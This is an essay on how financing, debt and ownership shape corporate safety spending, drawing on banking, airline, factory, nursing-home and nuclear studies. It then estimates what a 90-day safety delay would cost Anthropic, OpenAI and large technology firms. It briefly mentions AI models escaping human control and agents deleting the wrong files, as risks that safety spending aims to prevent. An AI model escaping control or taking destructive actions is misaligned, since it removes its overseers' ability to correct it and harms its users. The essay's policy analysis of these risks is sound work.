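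*A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997) compares two thrifts that had been similar before 1983. One converted to shareholder ownership and only then adopted a riskier strategy. It eventually failed, but still paid significant sums to its controlling shareholders. Two thrifts can't establish a general pattern, but the case shows how owners can take money out of a company while its risky strategy is ruining it.

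Mutuals also did better in the next housing crisis. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) compared small thrifts of both kinds and found that mutuals failed at a much lower rate between 2007 and 2013. The difference remained after adjusting for local economic shocks and other differences between the thrifts. Heavy lending for construction and land development was the only loan concentration that predicted failure.

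All these comparisons could still reflect differences in who chooses to run each type of thrift. Nineteenth-century New England offers a cleaner test, because new marriage laws changed how much some bankers could lose. The laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, which limited the liability of bankers who married after they took effect. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses this difference in liability to compare banks between 1867 and 1880.

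Banks whose managers married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They then lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were largest for bankers whose liability had fallen most, which makes it more likely that liability was the cause. Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, such as age, and the evidence comes from one region and one depression.

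The marriage laws changed only what a bank's managers stood to lose, not what caution cost the bank, so the study is evidence about willingness to take risks rather than the ability to afford safety.

### Making owners pay more than they invested

If banks take more risk when their owners have less to lose, increasing the owners' potential losses may reduce that risk. Some early American banks had double liability, so shareholders in a failed bank could lose their investment and owe up to roughly the same amount again. According to *Extended Liability at Early American Banks*, switching from limited to double liability changed how much banks in New York and Pennsylvania borrowed relative to their capital. Banks with double liability also had more concentrated shareholdings. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* recommends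 a modern version, partly because it would reduce the incentive to take risks without adding legal restrictions on what banks may do.

In the earlier worked example, the owner who owes 70 gets 22.5 on average from releasing a model immediately and 10 from waiting. Now suppose the rule requires the owner to pay K from personal wealth towards the unpaid debt if the release fails. Releasing is then worth 22.5 − 0.25K on average, so the owner waits if K is more than 50.

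However, paying lenders does not help outsiders. The debt-free owner who could get 70 from waiting and 75 from releasing has no lenders to repay, so the old banking rule would not change that decision. To change it, the rule would have to make owners liable to the people the model harms. The owner's personal wealth would then discourage a release in the same way as company assets that a court could seize.

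Extended liability would be harder to apply to a frontier developer than to a small bank. A court could pursue a wealthy founder, but it would struggle to collect from millions of small shareholders, many of whom own their shares through funds. Founders and large investors usually have more influence over a release, so a rule that applied only to them might bring much of the benefit. But it would also give them a reason to sell their shares to people with fewer assets.

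### Airlines and factories short of money

Safety work costs money long before it saves any, so a company that is short of cash may cut it even if its owners don't want to take more risk. Airlines are a good industry in which to look for this effect because serious accidents are hard to hide.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, comparing each airline's operating margin (roughly, profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) with its accident rate the following year. The comparison adjusted for flight length, the airline's experience, its foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected every airline.

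A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a fairly typical difference) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The basic estimate is imprecise and narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. But the effect was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average, which counts against the idea that good managers simply produce both profits and safety.

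The link between profitability and safety was strongest at the smaller airlines, and profitability had no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones. At small airlines, a profit margin one percentage point higher also went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, though they may just have reported more honestly. Rose suggests that large airlines may have found it easier to raise money or faced closer inspection. In either case, extra profit would add little safety at a company that could already pay for it.

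Safety may not rise steadily with profit. A later study by Madsen, as described by BYU, covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. For every 10% that an airline's financial performance was above or below its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely, so the most dangerous airlines were those close to their goals. A possible reason is that an airline near its target can reach it through small savings on safety, while an airline in serious trouble has less to gain from such savings.

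Workplace injuries offer a more direct test of how debt affects safety, and they are far more common than plane crashes. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched the injury records of American workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by about 22 cents per dollar of assets, or one standard deviation, the injury rate at its workplaces was 5.6% higher the following year. The rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day was 6.5% higher.

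These figures compare each workplace with itself over time. A company's past debts predicted its injuries but its future debts did not, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debts. Cohn and Wardlaw still warn against reading this as strong evidence of cause and effect. The company's cash balance and cash flow, for instance, had no clear relation to injuries in these comparisons.

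They therefore turned to three events that changed how much cash companies had. In 2004, the American government let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008, loans became hard to get, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then. Between 2002 and 2009, large swings in the price of oil changed how much oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

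In all three cases, either more cash was associated with fewer injuries or less cash with more injuries. For a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, the effect on injuries was 8.7% in the tax case, 11.9% in the credit crisis and 8.4% in the oil case. Injuries responded more strongly to the tax change and to oil prices at companies with more debt.

The tax change is the most convincing of these tests because injuries at the affected workplaces and the comparison group had followed almost the same trend beforehand. In the credit crisis, the two groups' trends already differed. The oil result rests on 150 workplaces belonging to only 19 companies. But the three events affected largely different companies, so unrelated errors are unlikely to have produced the same pattern each time.

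Safety managers told Cohn and Wardlaw that tight budgets were an important obstacle to their work. Official investigators partly blamed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. But Cohn and Wardlaw also cite a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations, as one might expect if debt forces managers to run a company more carefully. That study had a small sample and did not compare each company with itself over time.

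More money doesn't always make a company safer, because whatever brought in the money can also make safety more expensive. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* examines American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices they can't control. When prices rose, the mines had more money, but injury rates and breaches of safety rules rose substantially. Safety work takes time away from digging, and digging is worth more when prices are high. When mines got more cash without their output becoming more valuable, injuries fell. Extra cash evidently did make mines safer, but in a boom the rising cost of lost production outweighed that effect.

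### Private equity in nursing homes and factories

Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. These purchases seem to have reduced safety in American nursing homes, but they improved it in American factories and other workplaces. This suggests that strong profit motives and heavy debts are not enough to make a company dangerous.

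*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them. The data include 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans. In a simple comparison of homes before and after purchase, the share of patients who died during their stay or in the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, an increase of about 2%.

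The simple comparison is misleading because the homes began admitting healthier patients after the purchase, which hides any decline in care. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared patients by how close they lived to a home owned by private equity, relative to the alternatives. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, so this distance strongly affects where they go, but it is unrelated to their measured health. Using this method, they estimated that deaths increased by 11%.

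Care changed in ways that could explain the deaths. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily work of moving and washing patients, provided 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses for the sickest patients, but the extra deaths were mainly among patients at lower risk. The main weakness is that private equity firms chose which homes to buy. Death rates at those homes had not been rising beforehand, but the effect might differ at homes that the firms have not wanted. The effect also varied widely between patients, and a few may have benefited slightly.

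*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) examined workplaces of 244 listed companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. It compared injuries at these workplaces, from four years before each purchase to four years after, with injuries at workplaces of similar size in the same industry. Annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per hundred employees, or 11.1% to 15.0% of the average before the purchase.

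A company could produce such a result by recording fewer injuries, but surprise government inspections also found fewer violations after the purchases. The new owners also don't seem to have simply closed dangerous workplaces, since job losses were concentrated in the safer ones. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information, monitored operations more closely and made companies concentrate on their main business. Again, the evidence is weaker because the buyers chose their targets and may have looked for badly run companies that were easy to improve. The executives' explanation also rests largely on interviews.

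In both studies, debt itself seems to have made things worse. The decline in nursing home quality was concentrated in homes with larger debts and other liabilities, and injuries fell less after purchases that used more borrowed money. This agrees with Cohn and Wardlaw's findings on companies in general. The better results in factories therefore seem to come from how the new owners used their control, despite the debt they took on to buy it.

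### Nuclear plants and oil companies

American nuclear plants are perhaps the most encouraging case for people who think profit and safety can go together. Until the late 1990s, most belonged to utilities whose prices the government set based on their costs. Utilities then sold about half of the reactors to independent companies, which charged market prices for electricity. Some policymakers feared the new owners would ignore safety to save money.

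Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that changed owners with those that stayed with regulated utilities. Reactors under new owners had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and exposed their workers to less radiation. Hausman describes the individual estimates as noisy because such events are rare. The reactors under new owners also produced considerably more electricity, which might have been expected to create more opportunities for problems.

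Hausman thinks the new owners took more care because they lost so much money when a plant closed. Nuclear plants are cheap to run once built, and these earned large profits at market prices. A safety problem that closed a plant for months would cost its owner all the profits from those months. A regulated utility had less to lose because it could recover more of its costs through its prices.

The evidence for an improvement is weaker than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of emergency reactor shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Neither study found that the sales made plants less safe, but neither could measure the risk of a meltdown. Hausman had to assume that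 this risk rises and falls with the number of smaller problems.

Gilje (2016) found that oil and gas companies took less risk as their debt rose relative to their assets, which is evidence against the simple prediction that debt makes owners gamble. Pressure from lenders or managers' fear of bankruptcy could explain this. But Gilje measured the financial risk of the companies' investments, and a company can choose safe investments while neglecting its equipment. The result therefore conflicts with Esty's findings on thrifts more than with the findings on workplace injuries.

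### Why the results differ

The different results make more sense if we consider who bears the losses when safety gets worse. Owners who lose money after an accident have a reason to prevent one, so a stronger profit motive can make them more careful. If the losses fall on other people, the same motive gives owners a reason to cut back on safety. Four conditions seem to determine which happens. Nobody has tested all four against one another, so the table is an interpretation of the studies, and its entries for AI are rough judgements.

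| Condition that favours safety | Where it was strong | Where it was weak | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident stops revenue | Nuclear plants, which earn nothing while closed | Nursing homes, where poor care need not reduce income | Visible failures cost sales, but a model with a hidden danger can keep earning |
| A regulator inspects and can enforce its rules | Nuclear plants, which a regulator can close | Possibly smaller airlines, which may have had more freedom over safety spending | Varies by country, and inspectors need to know what to look for |
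| Buyers can judge quality | Factories, if we count workers, who may demand more pay for dangerous jobs | Nursing homes, whose patients often choose by distance | Customers can judge reliability much better than the risk of a catastrophe |
| Owners pay for failure | New England bankers whose household property was still at risk | Thrifts with shareholders and insured deposits | Owners can lose their investment, but not much more |

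The first two conditions depend on each other. A small safety problem costs a nuclear plant a great deal of revenue largely because a regulator can close the plant until the owner fixes the problem. Without that regulator, an owner might find it profitable to keep running a plant with a growing fault. Hausman therefore warns that the result might not hold if safety rules became less strict.

Information about quality helps only if buyers use it. The American government rates nursing homes on a scale of up to five stars, and homes' ratings fell after private equity firms bought them. But earlier research that Gupta and colleagues cite found that patients respond weakly or not at all to such ratings. About three quarters of the average home's revenue also comes from the government rather than from residents. The decline in quality was concentrated in homes that relied most on Medicare.

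Competition can improve safety, though not reliably. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta in which private equity ownership increased nurse availability in competitive markets and reduced it where a few nursing homes dominated. Families choosing between several homes may notice whether there are enough nurses. They would find it much harder to compare the chances of a rare fatal mistake, so competition is likely to improve the parts of safety that people can see.

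Factory owners lose money from injuries even when no court makes them pay. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury costs a company about $99,000 through higher wages for dangerous work, lost production and other effects, though they caution against relying too heavily on the figure. If it is even roughly right, a private equity firm that reduces injuries makes its company more valuable. Cohn and colleagues found that companies whose injuries fell more were more likely to list on the stock market later, which is usually the most profitable way for the owner to sell.

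### How far the comparison with AI goes

The evidence on money shortages probably applies best to AI developers. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety spending is an easy target for cuts because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. Much AI safety research also has slow, hard-to-measure benefits, so a developer that is struggling to pay for its chips is likely to spend less on it, even if nobody decides that safety matters less. If developers resemble Rose's airlines, extra cash should help a company in this position more than it helps one that already has plenty.

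The mining results suggest that rapid sales growth gives an AI developer money that could pay for a delay, but also raises the revenue it gives up in each week it waits. A share sale or a grant brings in money without making the next model more valuable, like the events that gave mines cash alone. We should therefore expect it to do more for safety than an equal amount earned from a sudden rise in demand.

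A more basic difference is that almost all of these studies measure how carefully a company runs an existing business, while slowing down in AI usually means postponing a new product. A nuclear operator that maintains its reactor well protects the income from it, but a developer that delays a model is sure to lose income to avoid a disaster that might not happen. A closer comparison would be a company that has finished building a reactor and must decide whether to test it for another three months before selling electricity. Hausman's explanation applies to plants already running, and the prospect of future profits could make the owner of an unopened plant more impatient.

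Rivals also matter more in AI. An airline that grounds an aircraft for repairs loses some fares but can usually expect to stay in business, whereas a developer that waits may permanently lose its position to rivals. None of these studies measured how that kind of competition affects safety.

Researchers also had many failures to count in these industries. Even so, the airlines in Rose's study had about 120 fatal accidents, which were too few to estimate the causes precisely. If the true accident rates of two equal groups of flights differed by 7.4%, a simple comparison would need around 5,300 accidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers studying AI could not wait for that many catastrophes.

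Counting smaller AI failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files or a model helping someone commit fraud, is a useful alternative only if the same precautions prevent both small failures and catastrophes. In factories, precautions against small accidents often don't prevent large ones. The aluminium company Alcoa once limited forklifts to four miles an hour to reduce collisions, which is sensible but does nothing to prevent an explosion. Similarly, an AI developer could make its models more reliable for customers, who notice everyday mistakes, without reducing the chance that a future model escapes human control.

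The size of the harm also weakens the lessons about liability. The New England bankers could lose enough of their own property to care whether their banks failed, and a factory owner can pay for an injury, but no shareholder could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Some disasters might also kill the owners, which would give them a strong personal reason for caution whatever their company owed. But they would still count only their own share of the loss, and the reason would disappear if they thought a disaster very unlikely. When their own lives are at risk, their beliefs about the danger may affect their decision more than how they financed the company.

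Hausman also warns that the owner of a plant facing closure has less reason to pay for repairs because it expects no future profits from the plant. The regulator then has to do more. An AI developer that expects its rivals to overtake it permanently could be in the same position, even if it has little debt and has always been careful.

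## What would a 90-day delay cost a developer that lives on revenue?

A developer that lives on revenue has to sell its models to pay for its chips and staff, because it has no older business to fund it through a bad quarter. Anthropic is the clearest example, and it has published detailed accounts since October 2026. It may actually face a long delay. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company's amended prospectus includes a new warning that AI may soon speed up its research enough to trigger extra rules under its own safety policy.

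The cost of a delay is a simple sum:

> cost of delay = compute paid for but idle + other fixed costs + revenue lost to rivals − income from other uses of the idle compute

Idle compute counts as a cost, even though the developer would have paid for it anyway, because the delay means paying for 90 more days of compute to get the same result. The other fixed costs are mainly pay for staff whose work has stopped. Lost revenue includes only sales that never come back, not those that arrive 90 days late.

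### Pausing training

Suppose Anthropic stopped all its research computing for 90 days, a much bigger step than pausing one training run. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that the company spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $9.6 billion per 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, so research took about 60% of its compute. If that share still holds, the idle research chips would cost about $5.8 billion.

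Research's share of compute spending may have risen since. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the same period. Research could therefore have taken as much as 73% of compute spending, which would raise the cost of the pause to $7.1 billion. Kahn also gives a figure of $9.7 billion for research compute alone, or $4.8 billion per 90 days, but this exceeds the filing's total for all compute, so it probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.

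On either estimate, the idle chips would cost Anthropic only 4% to 5% of the $131.9 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its listing raised more. Its other running costs, excluding share awards and donations, were roughly $4.5 billion in the quarter. Only part of that spending would be wasted, because many researchers could run safety tests during the pause.

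Anthropic could also recover some of the cost by using its research chips for other work. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that lets the company move work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so many of the research chips could probably serve customers. Anthropic seems to have had plenty of work for them in 2026. In the spring it acknowledged that demand was straining its systems, according to VentureBeat's *anthropic says it hit a 30 billion revenue run rate*. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones. If research chips could replace half of that, Anthropic would save $2.5 billion, or more than two fifths of the lower estimate.

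The saving depends on how quickly Anthropic can end those contracts. In May it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a 90-day pause, it would still owe $3.75 billion for the pause and save nothing during it. It could save the whole amount by giving notice 90 days before the pause began.

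Idle chips can also bring in new sales if customers are waiting for capacity. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute. If only 40% of that compute served customers, each dollar spent on serving them brought in about $4.30. At that rate, revenue from just under a quarter of the idle chips would cover the cost of all of them. But $4.30 is an average, and new customers may well pay less. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

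A pause in training is therefore cheapest when customers want more capacity than the developer can supply. If they already have all they want, the developer bears nearly the full $5.8 billion.

### Holding back or withdrawing a model

Holding back a finished model leaves few chips idle, because older models still serve customers and researchers can start on the next one. Nearly all of the cost is therefore lost revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion. If it would grow another 47% the following quarter with a new model and stay flat without one, a one-quarter delay would cost about $8 billion. That is close to a worst case for lost growth, since older models can also attract new customers.

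The third quarter gives a rough idea of what happens when a developer falls behind. Growth had been 144% in the previous quarter, and Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to Anthropic's models being weaker than its rivals' for a time. Growth of 144% a quarter could hardly have lasted, and summer may be a slow season, so weaker models probably explain only some of the difference. Revenue still rose by more than $5 billion in the third quarter.

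Lost customers may also come back. Sacra notes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and move work to whichever has the better model for it after each release. A delay would then cost Anthropic some sales until its new model came out. Permanent losses are more serious. If customers who account for 5% of revenue left for good, Anthropic would lose $0.8 billion during the 90 days and $3.4 billion in every later year, even if sales never grew.

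Withdrawing a model that customers already use costs more than delaying a new one, because the company loses existing sales at once. Suppose the model brings in half of Anthropic's revenue and half of its users accept an older model at the same price. Anthropic would then lose a quarter of its revenue, or $4.1 billion over 90 days. Serving fewer people would save little, because the company has already promised to pay for most of the chips. It could use the freed chips for research, but if the withdrawn model is dangerous enough, research that relies on it may have to stop too.

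A narrower restriction would cost less. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Cutting them all off for 90 days would cost $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion at third-quarter sales.

These examples suggest that a developer has a financial reason to test a model before release and not to withdraw it afterwards. Customers may hardly notice that a new model is three months late, but they will notice if a model they have built a product on disappears.

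### Why the same delay costs more later

Anthropic's compute bill will grow quickly even if it signs no more contracts. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in the October prospectus, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. By 10 November, total compute commitments had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), up $5.5 billion from the amendment eight days earlier.

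Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and another $380.9 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The table uses these sums to estimate the cost of 90 days, assuming that payments are spread evenly within each period and that research still uses 60% of the compute.

| Period | Compute bill per year | Bill for 90 days | Research share of the 90 days |
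|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2026 (actual spending, at a yearly rate) | $39 billion | $9.6 billion | $5.8 billion |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $17.4 billion | $10.5 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 (average) | $117 billion | $28.9 billion | $17.3 billion |

The same pause in research would cost about three times as much in 2028 as in the summer of 2026. The last row is probably too low, because Anthropic will sign more contracts and has already arranged some that the total leaves out. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) mentions an extra $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips for 2028 to 2031. The comparison is only approximate, because the first row is an accounting expense and the others are promised payments.

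Anthropic could survive a 90-day delay in the coming year even if it sold nothing. It would owe about $22 billion over those 90 days, with about $17.4 billion for compute and $4.5 billion for everything else. Its September reserves would cover about 18 months of spending at that rate, though it would have few customers left by then. At the average spending rate for 2028, the same reserves would last about a year.

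The contracts leave little room to postpone payments. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. If it falls short with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver on time. Choosing to delay for safety reasons doesn't give Anthropic the right to get out of these payments.

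Under a minimum-spending contract, the cost of a slow quarter depends on when the supplier counts the customer's spending. If Google counted only at the end of the contract, in 2033, Anthropic could make up for 90 days of low spending by spending more later, but it would have much less time to catch up if Google counted every year.

Anthropic also plans to replace its expensive short-term compute with long-term capacity in data centres that partners run for it. This will lower its costs in an ordinary quarter, but it will remove the contracts that Anthropic could most easily drop during a pause. By 2028, chips idled by a pause may also be harder to reuse. Anthropic was short of compute in 2026 but will have much more by then, and nobody knows yet whether customers will want it all.

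### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers far more than its customers have committed to pay it. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, which would cover about 71 days of the compute payments due over the following year.

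In its prospectus, Anthropic says it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, but it also expects growth to slow. Its compute bill from late 2027 averages $117 billion a year, 1.7 times its annualized third-quarter sales. The company could pay that bill from its reserves for a while, but it would need more sales or outside money to keep paying until 2030.

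*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) recounts a February 2026 interview in which Amodei described the danger of committing to compute before knowing future revenue. A developer has to reserve data centres one or two years before it uses them. If Anthropic's revenue continued to grow tenfold a year, it might in theory justify buying $1 trillion of compute a year. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company. Amodei said that if a developer is wrong about the growth rate by even a single year, "then you go bankrupt".

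The same arithmetic applies to a safety delay, because revenue can reach the forecast level but arrive too late. If a developer expects revenue to grow tenfold each year and that growth slips by 90 days, its revenue on any given date is 43% lower than planned. The $1 trillion in Amodei's example becomes $567 billion, well below the level that would already ruin the developer. If the developer expected revenue only to double each year, the same slip leaves it 16% short. How long a developer can delay therefore depends heavily on how much growth it expected when it signed its contracts.

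This calculation exaggerates the effect of holding back one model, because doing so wouldn't stop all growth. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic bases its commitments on a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. If growth is better than that, the extra revenue could pay for a delay.

The money to cover a 90-day delay might not be there when Anthropic needed it. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, and Anthropic responded by renting expensive extra compute and signing much larger contracts. This made business sense, since turning customers away would have helped its rivals. But each new contract raises the revenue Anthropic needs, so a company that keeps expanding as its revenue grows never builds up much money to cover a delay.

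### A rougher estimate for OpenAI

OpenAI needs outside money even without a delay. In July 2026 it gave a private presentation for a computing deal. The Financial Times reported on the presentation, and *科技巨头，爆雷* (2026), from the Chinese financial outlet 券商中国, relays the figures. OpenAI expected revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, but it also expected compute spending to bring its total free cash flow over those five years to minus $278 billion.

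Spread evenly, that is a shortfall of $13.7 billion every 90 days, against revenue of about $8.9 billion per 90 days in 2026. If a delay cost OpenAI a tenth of its sales over those 90 days, it would lose $0.9 billion, which is small compared with the money it already has to raise.

A lasting setback to revenue would be much worse. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow about 77% a year to get from $36 billion to $350 billion in four years. If a delay at the start of 2027 pushed that whole path back by 90 days, revenue would be about 13% lower on every later date, and OpenAI would have lost about $95 billion in sales by the end of 2030. If it didn't cut its spending, it would need a third more outside money than planned.

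That is an upper estimate, because OpenAI could spend less and might catch up after releasing its new model. The forecast may also be too optimistic, since a company negotiating for compute wants its supplier to believe it can pay. If so, OpenAI was less able to delay than its own figures suggest.

The biggest difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is that OpenAI may have to ask investors or suppliers for money during a 90-day delay, while Anthropic already holds enough to cover one. Anthropic's operations also brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, before investment in equipment.

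### Do business customers make it easier to wait?

A more hopeful view is that customers are a better source of money than investors. Amodei argues that businesses are steadier customers than consumers. A company that has built Claude into its accounting or software would find it inconvenient to switch, and may prefer a supplier that tests its models properly.

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even after accounting for those who left. But Anthropic released new models throughout that year, so although the figure shows that customers liked what they were getting, it doesn't show how many would have waited if a new model had been delayed.

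There is also evidence that business customers can leave quickly. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few such decisions could hurt its revenue. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that other customers have started to question their AI spending. They may be in no hurry for a newer model, but they have a reason to try a cheaper rival.

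Longer contracts would do more than goodwill to protect a developer's revenue during a delay. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments they can't cancel. These customers would keep paying while testing delayed a new model. The value of these and other committed purchases rose from $10.8 billion to $13.8 billion in the third quarter, but it is still a small fraction of what Anthropic owes.

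Revenue only partly frees a company from investors. A developer whose customers cover its bills can miss a sales target without asking anyone's permission. But Anthropic's operations produced only a small part of the $131.9 billion it held in September, and most of the rest came from investors. Its ability to wait in 2026 therefore comes more from money it had already raised than from its customers.

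Dependence on revenue probably encourages caution that improves the product but does little to encourage other kinds, because customers can judge reliability much better than they can judge the risk of a catastrophe.

### Paying for a pause in advance

A company whose growing bills make a delay harder to afford can prepare before it needs one. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that before approving a launch, boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. The model should show which computing bills continue, what the company still owes its customers, and what happens to its cash, its forecasts to investors and its employees' pay. The company should then keep enough money to sustain the delay.

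Anthropic could easily set aside a reserve for a 90-day delay now. About $22 billion, a sixth of what it held in September, would cover its compute and other costs for 90 days without revenue in the coming year. By 2028 the same protection would cost about $33 billion, so the board would have to add to the reserve as new contracts came in. OpenAI would find this harder because it would have to raise the reserve on top of the $278 billion it already expects to need.

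A reserve would make waiting less frightening and remove the excuse that the company can't afford to wait. But the cost estimate would come from managers who may want the launch to go ahead, and they could overstate it. The board would also have to protect the money from other uses, which would be hard when a rival had just bought more chips.

Sharma describes 90 days as a stress test and doesn't claim that every safety problem can be solved in that time. The reserve pays bills but doesn't bring back customers who have left. In the proposal's other two parts, Sharma wants companies to state who can order or override a pause and to set penalties for managers who ignore the rules, because a funded delay is of no use if nobody can or will order it.

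A board could reduce the cost of a delay as well as save for it. It could keep some compute on contracts it can end at short notice, or ask suppliers for the right to defer part of a minimum payment to a later year. Suppliers would charge for both. Short-term compute was the main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which gives some idea of the price.

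## Do cash-rich technology companies have more room to wait?

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could survive a much longer delay than a company that depends on selling AI models, because their older businesses would keep earning money. It is less clear whether they would choose to wait. Google held back a chatbot for years, then hurriedly announced one within ten weeks of a rival's launch.

The table covers July to September 2026, with debt at the dates shown.

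| Company | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Long-term debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | Probably over $100 billion (September 2026) |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $83.7 billion (June 2026) |
| Microsoft | $58.0 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | About $40 billion (March 2026) |

Alphabet's debt is an estimate based on the $46.5 billion it owed at the end of 2025 and the about $81 billion of notes it issued over the next nine months, some of which may have replaced older debt. Meta's capital spending comes from EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026) and its free cash flow from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains and $2.12 Billion in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026). These two figures imply its cash from operations. Meta's debt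 comes from its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026).

Microsoft's cash figures come from AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the company's earnings call. Microsoft's capital spending includes leased equipment, and it paid only $39.4 billion of this in cash. The company owed about $43 billion in mid-2025 and repaid $3 billion over the next nine months, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q3*.

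### Enough money to wait

Most of this capital spending goes on data centres and chips, and a company that slowed down could buy fewer of them. Alphabet would have broken even on free cash flow in the quarter with 18% less capital spending, and Meta with 6% less.

Suppose leaving Google DeepMind's research chips idle for 90 days cost $11.6 billion, twice the $5.8 billion that a similar pause might cost Anthropic. Alphabet's operations would bring in that much cash in about 25 days. The real cost could be much lower, because Google and Microsoft could both rent idle chips to their cloud customers. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising, so it would have fewer outside customers for spare chips,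 though it could use some of them to choose which posts and adverts people see.

Holding back a finished model wouldn't ruin these companies either. If a delay cut Meta's advertising revenue by a tenth, the company would lose about $25 billion a year. The $90.3 billion of cash and investments that Meta held in June would cover that loss for more than three years. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since advertisers pay to reach Meta's users and don't need its best AI model to do so.

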